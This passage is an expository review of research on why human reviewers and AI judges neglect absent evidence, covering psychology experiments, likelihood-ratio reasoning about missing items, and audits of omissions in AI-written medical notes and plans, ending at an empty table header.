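Sah and Read's marketing experiments (2020) are closer to ordinary shopping, where people can make both mistakes. Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* reports that people were much too forgiving when sellers deliberately left information out. They did not reliably notice the gap, and even those who did might not suspect that the seller had something to hide unless something strongly flagged the seller's failure to disclose. A warning that information is missing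 may therefore not be enough if it sounds routine.

In Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants made an estimate from evidence selected by a rule they knew. For example, suppose six clinics have scored a backup service from 1 to 5, and its website displays only the scores above 3, which are 5, 5 and 4 and average about 4.7. A reader who knows the rule can infer that the other three scores are each 1, 2 or 3. With no further information, she might guess that they average 2, which lowers her estimate for all six to about 3.3.

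Many of Enke's participants did the equivalent of answering 4.7, treating the average of what they could see as the average of everything. Enke tried several variations to find out why, and the results suggest that many participants didn't even think of the evidence they hadn't seen. How common the mistake was also depended on how much computation the problem required. This failure to notice is unusual because the participants had the information they needed to realise that something was missing. Similarly, somebody can know that a sales page shows only good reviews and still not think about the bad ones while reading it.

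The card and barkeeper experiments, like Jin and colleagues' game, mainly measure the second mistake, since participants were told explicitly what was absent. Their results suggest that pointing out an absence is not enough to make people use it properly. The two mistakes may still be related, because a student who read that a card had no B and forgot it a moment later would barely have noticed the absence.

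### Warnings, time and feedback

A warning can help people notice absent evidence without making them give it more weight. Rassin reduced the feature-positive effect in rule learning by telling participants that the solution to a problem might lie in an absence. In that task, they mainly needed to think of the right kind of rule. Eerland tried a similar warning with 66 students who read a criminal file that included several failed searches for evidence. Before judging the suspect, some students read that failing to find evidence can be as good a sign of innocence as finding it is of guilt. The others read a request to treat the file as a real case. The warning made students more aware of the absent evidence but did not change how much weight they gave it.

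A more elaborate warning in a second experiment did lower the students' estimates of guilt. This is encouraging, but students told that missing evidence favours a suspect might have lowered their estimates without thinking more carefully about what was missing. A stronger test would include a case where the absence of evidence means little, and check whether the warning made students overreact to it.

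People notice gaps more easily when they know what to look for, but the benefit can fade quickly. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, studied people choosing between products with incomplete descriptions. In the first of three experiments, 114 students first rated how important six features of a cable television package were to them. Some then chose a package immediately, and others came back a week later to choose. The students could also put off the decision.

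Across the three experiments, people who had to wait were less able to detect what was missing, more confident in their decision, and less likely to put it off. Hernandez and colleagues measured detection and confidence separately because they expected people who noticed a gap to become less confident and therefore more willing to postpone the decision. They also describe a 1991 experiment in which people read favourable comments about a bicycle's ride and handling but nothing about its durability. Those who rated its durability a week later rated it more highly, and with more confidence, than those who rated it straight away. They no longer realised that the description had not mentioned durability. A rater who read ONC's checklist last week may therefore get much less help from it than one who reads it just before opening the plan.

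Feedback seems to help with the second mistake. Jin and colleagues found that many receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be suspicious of silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. A buyer who has opened several boxes with no quality label and found poor goods in each will probably stop trusting the next one.

Outside the laboratory, buyers often don't get that kind of feedback. A receiver in a game can learn the hidden fact within seconds, but a clinic that buys a backup service without seeing its test score may not learn how good the service is until it needs to restore data, perhaps years later. If the restore fails, the clinic may blame a faulty disk and never connect the loss with the score that the company withheld.

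## Theory: what an absence is worth as evidence and what it costs to find

The students in the card experiments gave too little weight to missing letters, but paying more attention to absences in general is not the remedy, because most of them mean nothing. The clinic's plan doesn't mention the weather on Friday or the colour of the server, and a rater who stopped to consider every such absence would never finish reading. Whether she is wrong to neglect an absence depends on how much it would have told her and how much work it would have taken to find.

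### The rarity defence

Others besides Newman, Wolff and Hearst have defended people's attention to what is present on the grounds that most features are rare. The best-known version of this rarity defence concerns the Wason selection task, a puzzle that McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) describe in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. People say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They tend to choose A and 2, which match the rule's wording. On the usual logical reading they should choose A and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule.

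Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the common choice makes sense if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger population in which vowels and even numbers are rare. Similarly, a doctor testing whether a certain mushroom makes people ill would question people who ate it and people who are ill. She might also learn something from a healthy person who had eaten it, but nearly all the healthy people she questioned would not have.

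McKenzie and Mikkelsen apply this reasoning to judgements about whether two things are related, such as a gene and a personality trait. In decades of experiments, people gave the most weight to cases where both were present and the least to cases where both were absent. Researchers usually called this an error, because the standard measure of correlation gives equal weight to all four combinations of presence and absence. McKenzie and Mikkelsen reply that people are trying to work out whether the two things are related in general, and some cases are more informative about that than others.

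Suppose 10% of people have the gene and 10% have the trait. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people will have both and 81% will have neither. If they have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will have both and 85.5% will have neither. Meeting someone with both is therefore 5.5 times as probable if the gene and trait are related, while meeting someone with neither is only 1.06 times as probable. The values 5.5 and 1.06 are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses.

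The defence depends on presence being rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen think it usually is, at least for the things people have words for. Most things are not red, and most people do not have a fever. Where a language has a simple word for a category but not for its opposite, the category is generally the smaller of the two.

If people are responding to rarity, they should give more weight to absences when absence is the rarer case. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this with 160 students, who first saw 50 profiles showing how common an unfamiliar gene and trait were. When the gene and trait were rare, 16% of the students thought a person with neither was better evidence of a relation than a person with both, compared with 39% when they were common. The difference fits the prediction, but even when the gene and trait were common, most students preferred the person with both.

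In a second experiment, with 306 students, familiar material produced a larger change. Some students judged whether emotional problems were related to dropping out of school, knowing that both were rare. When the records said whether each pupil was "emotionally disturbed" and had "dropped out", most students chose the pupil with two yeses as the better evidence. When the records instead said whether each pupil was "emotionally healthy" and had "graduated", most chose the pupil with two noes, who was also a disturbed pupil who had dropped out. Students who judged an unfamiliar gene and personality type mostly chose two yeses however the records were labeled.

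McKenzie and Mikkelsen acknowledge that some students may have translated "not healthy and did not graduate" into "disturbed and dropped out", and so reasoned about something present. The clinic's rater could do the same, since "an untested backup" is as easy to think about as a wrong file name. But she could do so only after noticing that the test was missing.

### Two features of a plan

Suppose the clinic had a large collection of old plans and knew which had proved sound. It might find that a network diagram appeared in 10% of the sound plans and 2% of the unsound ones, and a restore test in 90% of the sound plans and 50% of the unsound ones. These figures are invented, but they show that one absence can be much stronger evidence than another.

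| Feature | In sound plans | In unsound plans | When present | When absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network diagram | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 for "sound" | 1.09 to 1 for "unsound" |
| Restore test | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 for "sound" | 5 to 1 for "unsound" |

A diagram is five times as common in sound plans as in unsound ones, so finding one is good evidence that a plan is sound. Its absence is almost no evidence either way, because 98% of unsound plans lack a diagram and so do 90% of sound ones. A missing restore test is good evidence that a plan is unsound, because 50% of unsound plans lack one and only 10% of sound plans do. Finding a test is only weak evidence that a plan is sound, since half of the unsound plans have one too.

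If 80% of the AI system's plans are sound, the odds that a given plan is sound are 4 to 1 before the rater reads it. A missing diagram lowers them to about 3.7 to 1, or 79%, so a rater who ignores it is off by only about one percentage point. A missing restore test lowers them to 0.8 to 1, or 44%, so a rater who ignores it still thinks the plan is probably sound when it is more likely to be unsound.

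These two cases follow a general rule. Let *s* be the share of sound plans with a feature and *u* the share of unsound plans with it, and suppose the feature is commoner in sound plans, so that *s* is larger than *u*. The likelihood ratio is *s*/*u* when the feature is present and (1 − *u*)/(1 − *s*) when it is absent. Absence tells the rater more than presence when

(1 − *u*)/(1 − *s*) > *s*/*u*.

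Multiplying both sides by *u*(1 − *s*) gives

*u* − *u*² > *s* − *s*²,

which rearranges to

(*s* − *u*)(*s* + *u*) > *s* − *u*.

Since *s* − *u* is positive, both sides can be divided by it, leaving

*s* + *u* > 1.

The sum is 0.12 for the diagram, so its presence is more informative than its absence. The sum is 1.40 for the restore test, so the reverse is true. If sound and unsound plans are equally common, a sum above 1 means that more than half of all plans have the feature, so its absence is rarer than its presence. McKenzie and Mikkelsen prove a similar rule, that a person with both the gene and the trait is more informative than a person with neither if the frequencies of the gene and the trait add up to less than 1.

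Nearly all sound documents contain their required items. If 99% of sound plans include an item, its absence is stronger evidence of whether a plan is sound than its presence, unless fewer than 1% of unsound plans include it. The habit of attending to what is present therefore works well for rare features but fails on required items, where failure does the most harm.

### People who had the numbers

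People do not reliably correct this habit when given the frequencies. Rusconi and McKenzie (2013), in *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing*, asked 110 students to imagine a planet with equal numbers of two kinds of invisible creature, Gloms and Fizos. The students knew what percentage of each kind had a certain feature, heard a creature answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it had that feature, and estimated which kind it was.

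In one problem, 98% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos had the feature. A "yes" makes it 66% probable that the creature is a Glom, and a "no" makes it 96% probable that it is a Fizo. The students should therefore have been 30 percentage points more confident after a "no", but on average they were 5.6 points more confident after a "yes". When 50% of Gloms and 2% of Fizos had the feature, they should have been 30 points more confident after a "yes", but they were 10.4 points more confident. They were also 8.2 points more confident after a "yes" in a problem where both answers were equally informative.

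The students had to subtract from 100 to find how many creatures lacked each feature, so Rusconi and McKenzie gave another 94 students those figures too. This removed the preference for "yes" in the 98% and 50% problem, but these students were only 0.6 points more confident after a "no", still far short of 30. Slowiaczek and colleagues had found much the same in 1992 with 90% and 50%, the frequencies assumed here for the restore test. Confidence after the two answers should have differed by 19 points, but it differed by only 2 to 4.

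These results limit the rarity defence. Rarity may explain where the habit comes from, but people who know that a feature is common should stop relying on the habit, and the students only partly did. Rusconi and McKenzie report that people in an earlier study came closer to the right answers when the problem was about the heights of men and women, which fits the finding about school records. A rater who has worked with many backup plans may therefore treat a missing restore test more sensibly than a rater who has only read that 90% of sound plans include the test.

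### Absences that ought to be surprising

In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater examined what people conclude when something has not happened. It could still happen, or it may never happen. Bayesian reasoning, which revises beliefs using likelihood ratios, supports "never" more strongly the more surprising the absence is.

For example, suppose a rater has read ten plans by one AI system and none included a restore test. If the system included a test in half its plans, the probability of finding none in ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so the ten plans favour "never" over "half the time" by about 1,000 to 1. If it included a test in 5% of its plans, the probability would be about 60%, and the same ten plans would favour "never" by only about 1.7 to 1.

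In two experiments, people distinguished coincidental absences from meaningful ones in line with a simple Bayesian model. They did better than the students did with Gloms and Fizos. Perhaps an absence that violates an expectation attracts attention by itself, whereas people have to work out what a percentage implies.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the idea that an absence counts as evidence when one would have strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they still argue from what they have not found. Brewer explains that an absence is useful because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio already allows for weak evidence, since even the missing diagram counted slightly against the plan, but it does not measure this use. A rater who sees no network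 diagram could reasonably ask whether anyone has checked which machines still send data to the old server. The answer might matter a great deal, even though the missing diagram barely changed her opinion of the plan.

### What it takes to find an omission

The rater can use a likelihood ratio to judge how much a missing restore test should matter. But she has to notice that it's missing first, and that can require a different kind of work from finding a false statement.

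| Claim about the plan | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| It contains a false statement | One quoted sentence and a fact that contradicts it |
| It contains no false statements | A check of every sentence |
| It lacks a required item | The name of the item, a reason why the plan needs it, and a search of the whole plan |
| It lacks no required items | The full list of required items, each found in the plan |

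A reviewer can check every sentence in the plan, which ends on page two, but the plan doesn't list the items it should contain. Chen and colleagues formalize this argument in their Observation 2. They imagine a reviewer who checks a list of items without knowing the complete set of correct ones. She can name any candidate and learn with certainty whether it belongs in the complete set. But she has too few questions to ask about every candidate that is not on the list, and she isn't told how many items the complete set contains or what categories it must cover.

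Suppose a database move could involve 1,000 steps and the plan contains 30 of them. A reviewer can find every step that does not belong by asking about those 30. To be sure that nothing is missing, she has to ask about the other 970. If she asks about 969 of them and learns that none is needed, the last one may still be required. She would have received the same answers either way, so she cannot certify that the plan is complete. The proof relies on pairs like this, two complete sets that differ only in something the reviewer never asked about.

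The observation applies to people as much as to language models, because it concerns only the information a reviewer has. She can't rule out an omission, but as Chen and colleagues point out, she may still notice one. An experienced administrator might ask about the restore test first. If someone told the reviewer that a complete plan had 31 steps and that all 30 of hers belonged, she would know one was missing, but she would still have to think of the missing step to repair the plan. If she suggests additions freely, some may be wrong.

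Assuming that the rater gets certain answers without effort also makes false statements look easier to find than they are. To learn whether the copy command covers the whole database, the clinic's rater might have to run it, which could take hours, while the missing restore test might occur to her in seconds. So the argument doesn't imply that every reviewer will catch more false statements than omissions. Its prediction is clearest when false statements are easy to check and the required items are hard to think of.

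Chen and colleagues also conclude that repeated review does not make a plan more complete if reviewers only delete errors. Suppose that 27 of the plan's 30 steps belong there and another 5 required steps are missing. Deleting the 3 wrong steps raises the share of steps that belong from 90% to 100%, but the plan still contains only 27 of the 32 required steps, or 84%, however many times reviewers read it.

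### Comparing the explanations

There are now four main explanations for why people neglect absences, and they differ on who should do better and under what conditions.

| Explanation | Experts | Readers with a source in hand | Familiar templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience: present things attract attention | Little benefit, unless training makes a gap stand out | Better if they start from the source, where the item is present | Large benefit, because an empty field is visible |
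| Associative learning: "no" signals take longer to learn | Better after feedback on many cases where the item was missing | No direct benefit | Better if they have seen what follows from a gap in that template |
| Rarity: people assume that presence is rare and so more informative | Better where they know that an item is usually present | Better if they expect the document to keep what the source contains | Large benefit, because most copies contain the item |
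| Cost of listing: readers have to think of the missing item themselves | Better to the extent that they think of more required items | Most of the difficulty disappears | The difficulty disappears for items on the template only |

The evidence on experts gives some support to the idea that absences are hard to notice because listing what could be there takes effort. People who knew a lot about bicycles thought of more of the features missing from a set of comments. It is harder to explain why the mechanics hardly allowed for causes of failure that they knew well when a diagram left them out. One possible reason, from associative learning, is that mechanics get feedback on repairs but not on incomplete diagrams.

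If people miss absences because they are less salient, readers who have a source should find omissions easier or harder to notice depending on which document they start from. Agostinelli and colleagues' experiments with drawings gave some support to this. If the effort of listing what might be missing were the whole explanation, having the source would remove most of the difficulty whichever document the reader started from. Chen and colleagues' own results count against that, since a language model that could see every candidate still handled omissions less well than wrong inclusions.

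The effort of listing required items also can't explain why people undervalue an absence that someone has pointed out to them. The students in Milan knew which letters were missing from each card, and Rusconi and McKenzie's students heard the creature say "no". Rarity explains these results better, but only if people assume it out of habit in problems where it doesn't apply. Pigeons and rats don't list required items either, and the slow growth of a "no" signal in the Rescorla-Wagner model still explains their behaviour better.

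The explanations are compatible because they account for different mistakes. Salience and the effort of listing what could be missing explain why a rater might never think of the restore test, while rarity and associative learning explain why she might notice that it is missing but consider its absence minor.

All four explanations predict that a familiar template will help in at least some conditions, so templates are a poor way to choose between them. But the explanation based on the effort of listing also implies that a template helps only with the items it contains. Suppose the clinic's template has boxes for the schedule, the commands and the staff on duty, but none for a restore test. The rater may see that every box is filled and look no further, much as the people with the shortened fault tree gave too little weight to "all other problems".

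## Omissions in AI-written documents and how often human reviewers catch them

Whether a rater should spend time looking for omissions depends partly on how common they are. Most counts of omissions come from medical notes, because researchers can compare a note with the transcript of the consultation and see what was left out.

### Counting omissions in medical notes

In *One note in three*, the audit that gave AI reviewers strict and lenient instructions, Fox and colleagues compare their results with three earlier audits. Omissions were the most common kind of error in all three earlier audits, but not in Fox and colleagues' own. Biro and colleagues (2025) had resident doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and then flag the errors in the notes. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products and graded the notes against a rubric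 for each case. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4, and two clinical experts scored its notes against a list of key elements.

| Audit | What the reviewers did | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Scored notes against a list of key elements | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, first product | Flagged errors after reading the consultation aloud | 83% |
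| Anderson and colleagues | Graded notes against a rubric for each case | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, second product | Flagged errors after reading the consultation aloud | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | Proposed possible errors, then tried to refute them | 23.1% |

The reviewers in the last row were AI models. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model read each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

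Many of the omissions would be easy to miss. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. In another, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note listed a prescription and omitted the patient's allergy status.

Notes written by people also leave things out. When Fox and colleagues used AI models to check one set of 53 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations, 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts. Omissions may be common in medical notes because a note is much shorter than a consultation, whoever writes it.

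### Why the audits disagree

Eleven of the twelve readings behind the last row were each meant to find one particular kind of error, and for ten of them that was something other than an omission, such as a wrong dose or an invented date. The low share in that row therefore does not mean that these three scribes omitted less than the others. A list of key elements, like the one Kernberg and colleagues' experts used, has the opposite bias, because checking a note against it reveals every listed element that is missing, but the list can't cover every possible invention.

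The attempt to refute each proposed error also removed more omissions than false statements. The models accepted 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the proposed inventions, but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. They could check a dose against the transcript, but for an omission they also had to judge whether the fact belonged in the note, and they were instructed to reject anything they could defensibly reject.

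But strictness cannot explain most of the gap between 23.1% and the earlier figures. In a sample of 115 notes, omissions made up 31.1% of the possible errors before anyone tried to refute them, so even a reviewer who accepted every one would have reported a share far below 54%. The rest of the gap must come from what the reviewers looked for or from the scribes. Biro and colleagues' reviewers used the same method for both products and found omission shares 29 percentage points apart, so the scribes do differ.

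Fox and colleagues also had a model examine 40 of the proposed omissions that their reviewers had rejected. In 17 cases, the reviewers had considered the fact unimportant, and in 9 they had decided that a note of that kind did not need it. In another 10, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some other audits would count a fact as missing if it appeared only in the wrong section. This stricter rule is reasonable, because a doctor who checks the allergy section before prescribing may never see an allergy recorded under family history, but it produces a higher count of omissions.

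Audits can agree more closely when they count notes with omissions instead of individual errors. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to evaluate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and the physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they examined. These percentages count a note once however many omissions it has, and the number of other errors doesn't affect them. The agreement may still be partly luck, because the two studies used very different methods and physicians can report only the omissions they notice.

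The share of notes with any error depends heavily on the reviewer and the instructions. Of the 115 sampled notes, the stricter of the two main models found an error in 27.8%, and the other found one in 54.8% under the same instructions. With the lenient instructions, the stricter model found an error in 96.5%. A clinic that compares "31.3%" in a sales brochure with a rival's figure from a different audit could easily choose the worse scribe.

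### Who decides what was required

The problem remains when clinicians decide what counts. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians some errors that their AI reviewers had accepted and some important ones that the reviewers had rejected, without saying which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 rejected errors to be genuine, which suggests that their own standard is closer to the lenient instructions than to the strict ones. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 errors they saw, so they might have agreed with almost any error that somebody pointed out.

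Two clinicians who judge the same possible omissions can also disagree. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that compares AI-written summaries of hospital stays with the patients' records and ranks what may be missing. Two clinicians separately reviewed its ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. For a rival system's suggestions, the figures were 3.32 and 0.68. Requiring both clinicians to agree, rather than accepting either opinion, would therefore cut an audit's count of omissions by about half for the first system and about four-fifths for the rival.

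Clinicians sometimes agree much better than this. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had two clinicians identify the sentences in a source document that a summary should have covered but did not. Their agreement was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for transcripts of consultations, where 1 means they chose exactly the same sentences. By contrast, Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and agreed only slightly more than chance (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

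People may also disagree about how much an error matters. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports that they intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing what had been planted. Of the invented findings they recorded, they rated 71% as insignificant. A study that counted every planted error as serious would have made the errors look much more serious than the radiologists judged them to be.

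### Short summaries of long documents

Bedi and colleagues' data show how much the length of the source affects an omission count. They used a language model to summarise five kinds of document and a stronger one to look for errors. Using a human-written summary as a guide, the stronger model counted a source sentence as an omission if its content belonged in a good summary but was missing from the first model's. The last two columns of the table show the share of source sentences counted as omissions and the share of summary sentences that the source did not support.

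| Document | Average sentences in the source | Source sentences omitted | Summary sentences unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 7.9 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Transcripts of consultations | 52.0 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Hospital records | 115.3 | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 43.5% | 4.4% |
| Sets of notes for hospital discharge | 358.5 | 61.0% | 8.5% |

The share of unsupported sentences varies little, but the share of omissions is four to six times as high for the three longer kinds of document as for the two shorter ones. The discharge summaries averaged about 36 sentences, and by this count each omitted the content of about 219 source sentences. Some of those source sentences probably repeated one another, as hospital notes often do, but a 36-sentence summary could hardly have covered them all. The figure may reflect how short the summaries were more than how poorly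 the model selected their contents.

Bedi and colleagues open by reviewing earlier work, in which omission rates range from 3–4% to 47%. The low figure comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors checked AI-written notes and found that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note should have included but didn't. The high figure comes from an evaluation of whole consultations. A note that omits the content of two sentences from a 50-sentence transcript has an omission rate of 4% by the first measure but counts as a failure by the second.

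### Required items that are present but inadequate

The clinic's plan would not be much better if it told the technician to test the backup by checking that the file existed. A simple count of omissions could miss this problem because the plan would contain a test. Roy's study of answers in English and Bengali shows how much such a count can miss.

Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, tested three language models on 157 tasks outside medicine. The tasks included fixing technical faults, responding to security threats and supporting decisions, and each had closely matched English and Bengali versions. Roy listed the required items for each task before running any model. He marked 348 of the 743 items as critical, meaning that omitting any one of them could create a serious safety risk, defeat the task or badly distort its conclusion. An AI judge then scored every response and recorded whether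 each unmet item was missing, wrong or insufficient.

| Model and language | Critical items not fully met | Of these, omitted | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, English | 7 | 0 | 91.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Bengali | 8 | 0 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English | 35 | 1 | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Bengali | 67 | 6 | 41.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B, English | 43 | 5 | 58.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Bengali | 69 | 8 | 45.2% |

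Roy compared omission rates between the languages, as planned, and found no detectable difference. But the two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, fell short on 58 more critical items in Bengali than in English, and omissions accounted for only 8 of the 58. In most of the others, the response addressed the item but got it wrong or left out a necessary detail, such as the condition attached to a safeguard.

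One task was to say what to do first when a user's files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and will not open, which can be a sign of an attack. Qwen's English answer included advice to disconnect the computer from the internet and leave the files alone. Its Bengali answer left out disconnecting and added advice to remove any virus and restore the system to an earlier date, which could destroy evidence. A count of omissions would include the missing step but not the added advice, which could do as much harm.

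The AI judge seems to have distinguished omissions from other failures fairly reliably. A native Bengali speaker checked 81 critical items without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge about whether the item was missing in 79 cases.

The models omitted about 1% of critical items across the six rows of the table, far less than the medical audits might suggest. This may be because writing a medical note requires selecting from a long conversation, while these responses answered fairly specific requests. The result also depends on how complete Roy's lists are. If the person who drew up a list for the clinic's database move did not think of a restore test, a plan without one could get a perfect score.

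Whether a gap counts as an omission also depends on how the list divides its items. If the clinic's list had separate items for making a backup and testing it, the missing test would be an omission. If it had a single item for "a tested backup", the same plan would have an inadequate backup and no omission. Roy's rules divide requirements wherever someone could assess them separately, which should make this ambiguity less common.

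### Physicians and drafted messages

AI scribe vendors often point out that a clinician reads and signs every note, and regulators rely on this too. According to Fox and colleagues, Great Britain does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises consultations for a clinician to review. Their audit counted errors in the notes before any clinician had reviewed them, so it does not show how many of them a clinician would catch.

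Biro and colleagues measured this in a second 2025 study by asking 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts had serious flaws. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

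The physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. According to the epocrates summary, 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately correct each flaw. Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, so the other 15 missed it. About 13 must have missed each of the other three flaws for the overall average to be two thirds.

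That gives a detection rate of 25% for the ketoacidosis and roughly 35% for each of the others. Fox and colleagues conclude that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas the AI judges they tested did much worse on omissions. They rightly describe the comparison as only indicative.

With only 20 physicians, the rates are imprecise. A rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%, and a rate of 35% with one of about 18% to 57%. More physicians would narrow these ranges, but the comparison would still depend on two drafts of each kind. If the researchers had replaced the misspelled medicine with an obvious mistake that 18 of the 20 physicians caught, the average detection rate for factual errors would have been about 63% instead of 35%. The study would then have seemed to show that omissions are much harder to catch.

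The ketoacidosis draft is also debatable as an example of an omission. It did not mention the dangerous condition, but it also implied that the child had a stomach virus, which was probably false. A physician could have caught the flaw by disagreeing with that suggestion, without first noticing that anything was missing. The blood-clot draft may be similar if it made the symptoms sound less urgent than they were. The clinic's plan contains no such false statement to draw attention to the missing restore test.

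So we can't tell from the study whether people find omissions harder to catch than false statements. It is stronger evidence that experienced reviewers often miss serious flaws of both kinds when they have to rely on their own knowledge, as the clinic's rater does. At least 65% of the physicians missed each flaw, but only 35% to 45% sent each flawed draft without any changes, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft without fixing the flaw.

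Most of the drafts were sound, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because they found so few problems, much as people searching for rare targets stop looking too soon. In ordinary use, physicians may have more to correct. AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

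### Reviewers who can compare the text with a source

Reviewers should find more omissions when they have the source in front of them, and the results broadly agree. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians did 75 reviews in total, checking AI-written summaries against the source for omissions. Unaided, they found 50.4% of the omissions. That is about twice the detection rate for the ketoacidosis draft, but the task was different and these clinicians were looking specifically for omissions.

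They still missed half of the omissions, even though they could have found each one by comparing the two texts. This suggests that having to think of the missing item is only part of the difficulty. A reader who has the source must still go through it, decide which facts matter and check whether the summary includes each one. If she starts from the summary, she can easily miss omissions, as the clinic's rater could with the minutes.

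Bedi and colleagues then gave the clinicians software that highlighted source sentences the summary had probably omitted. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%, and the clinicians and software together caught 79.0% of the omissions. Reviews did not take longer. Because only three clinicians took part, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

This kind of highlighting might help less with longer documents. In separate tests on the sets of discharge notes, the software had to highlight an average of 236 of the 359 source sentences to include about 91% of the omissions, so a clinician who followed the highlights would still have to read about two thirds of the source. To include about 95% of the unsupported statements, it had to highlight only 8 of the 36 summary sentences. With radiology findings, it highlighted only about two source sentences and one summary sentence, so both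 checks were quick. The researchers set slightly different targets for the two kinds of error, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 236 sentences and 8.

Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. They caught 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. A missing word often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense, which should make it easier to notice than a missing restore test. The wide range is another reason for caution about studies with few reviewers, because their results could vary greatly depending on who took part.

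Gertz and colleagues found detection rates near the top of that range among radiologists. They planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 radiology reports, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists caught 80.0%. These totals could hide a large difference between kinds of error. If a quarter of the planted errors were omissions, a radiologist who missed 40% of the omissions but caught everything else would still catch 90% of the errors overall.

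Inventions made up 57% of the errors that the radiologists in *RadMatch* logged, and omissions made up 9%. These figures alone do not show that omissions were harder to catch, because the shares also depend on how many errors of each kind the researchers planted. The radiologists also read 16 reports with no planted errors, each report twice, and recorded only three errors in those 32 readings, none of them significant. Careful readers can apparently find many planted errors while rarely objecting to sound text, at least in radiology reports.

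Even so, many researchers expect omissions to be harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical and dental notes, says that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often writes the wrong word, which a reader can see on the page, so this result may be a poor guide to how well reviewers would notice a diagnosis missing from a fluent note.

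Fox and colleagues collected no human detection rates for facts that are left out of one section of a note but still mentioned in another. For example, a plan might lack a restore test but refer to "the restored backup".

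## Whether AI judges notice omissions

The clinic's rater could ask an AI judge to criticise the plan before she approves it, but this would help her catch the missing restore test only if the judge can notice omissions. In recent tests, language models have mostly been much worse at spotting omissions than false or added content, although their performance depends heavily on how people use them.

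### Lines deleted from a text

The simplest of these tests is *AbsenceBench*. Researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from a text, gave a language model both the original and the shortened copy, and asked it to list exactly what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to software). A short program could get every answer right by comparing the two versions.

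The researchers used a score called F1, which penalises wrong answers as well as missed ones. It combines recall, the share of the missing lines that the model lists, with precision, the share of its listed lines that really are missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a poem has 300 lines and the researchers delete 30. A model that copied out the whole original would list all 30 missing lines, so its recall would be 100%. But its precision would be 10%, and its F1 about 18%. The table shows the F1 scores of some of the models.

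| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
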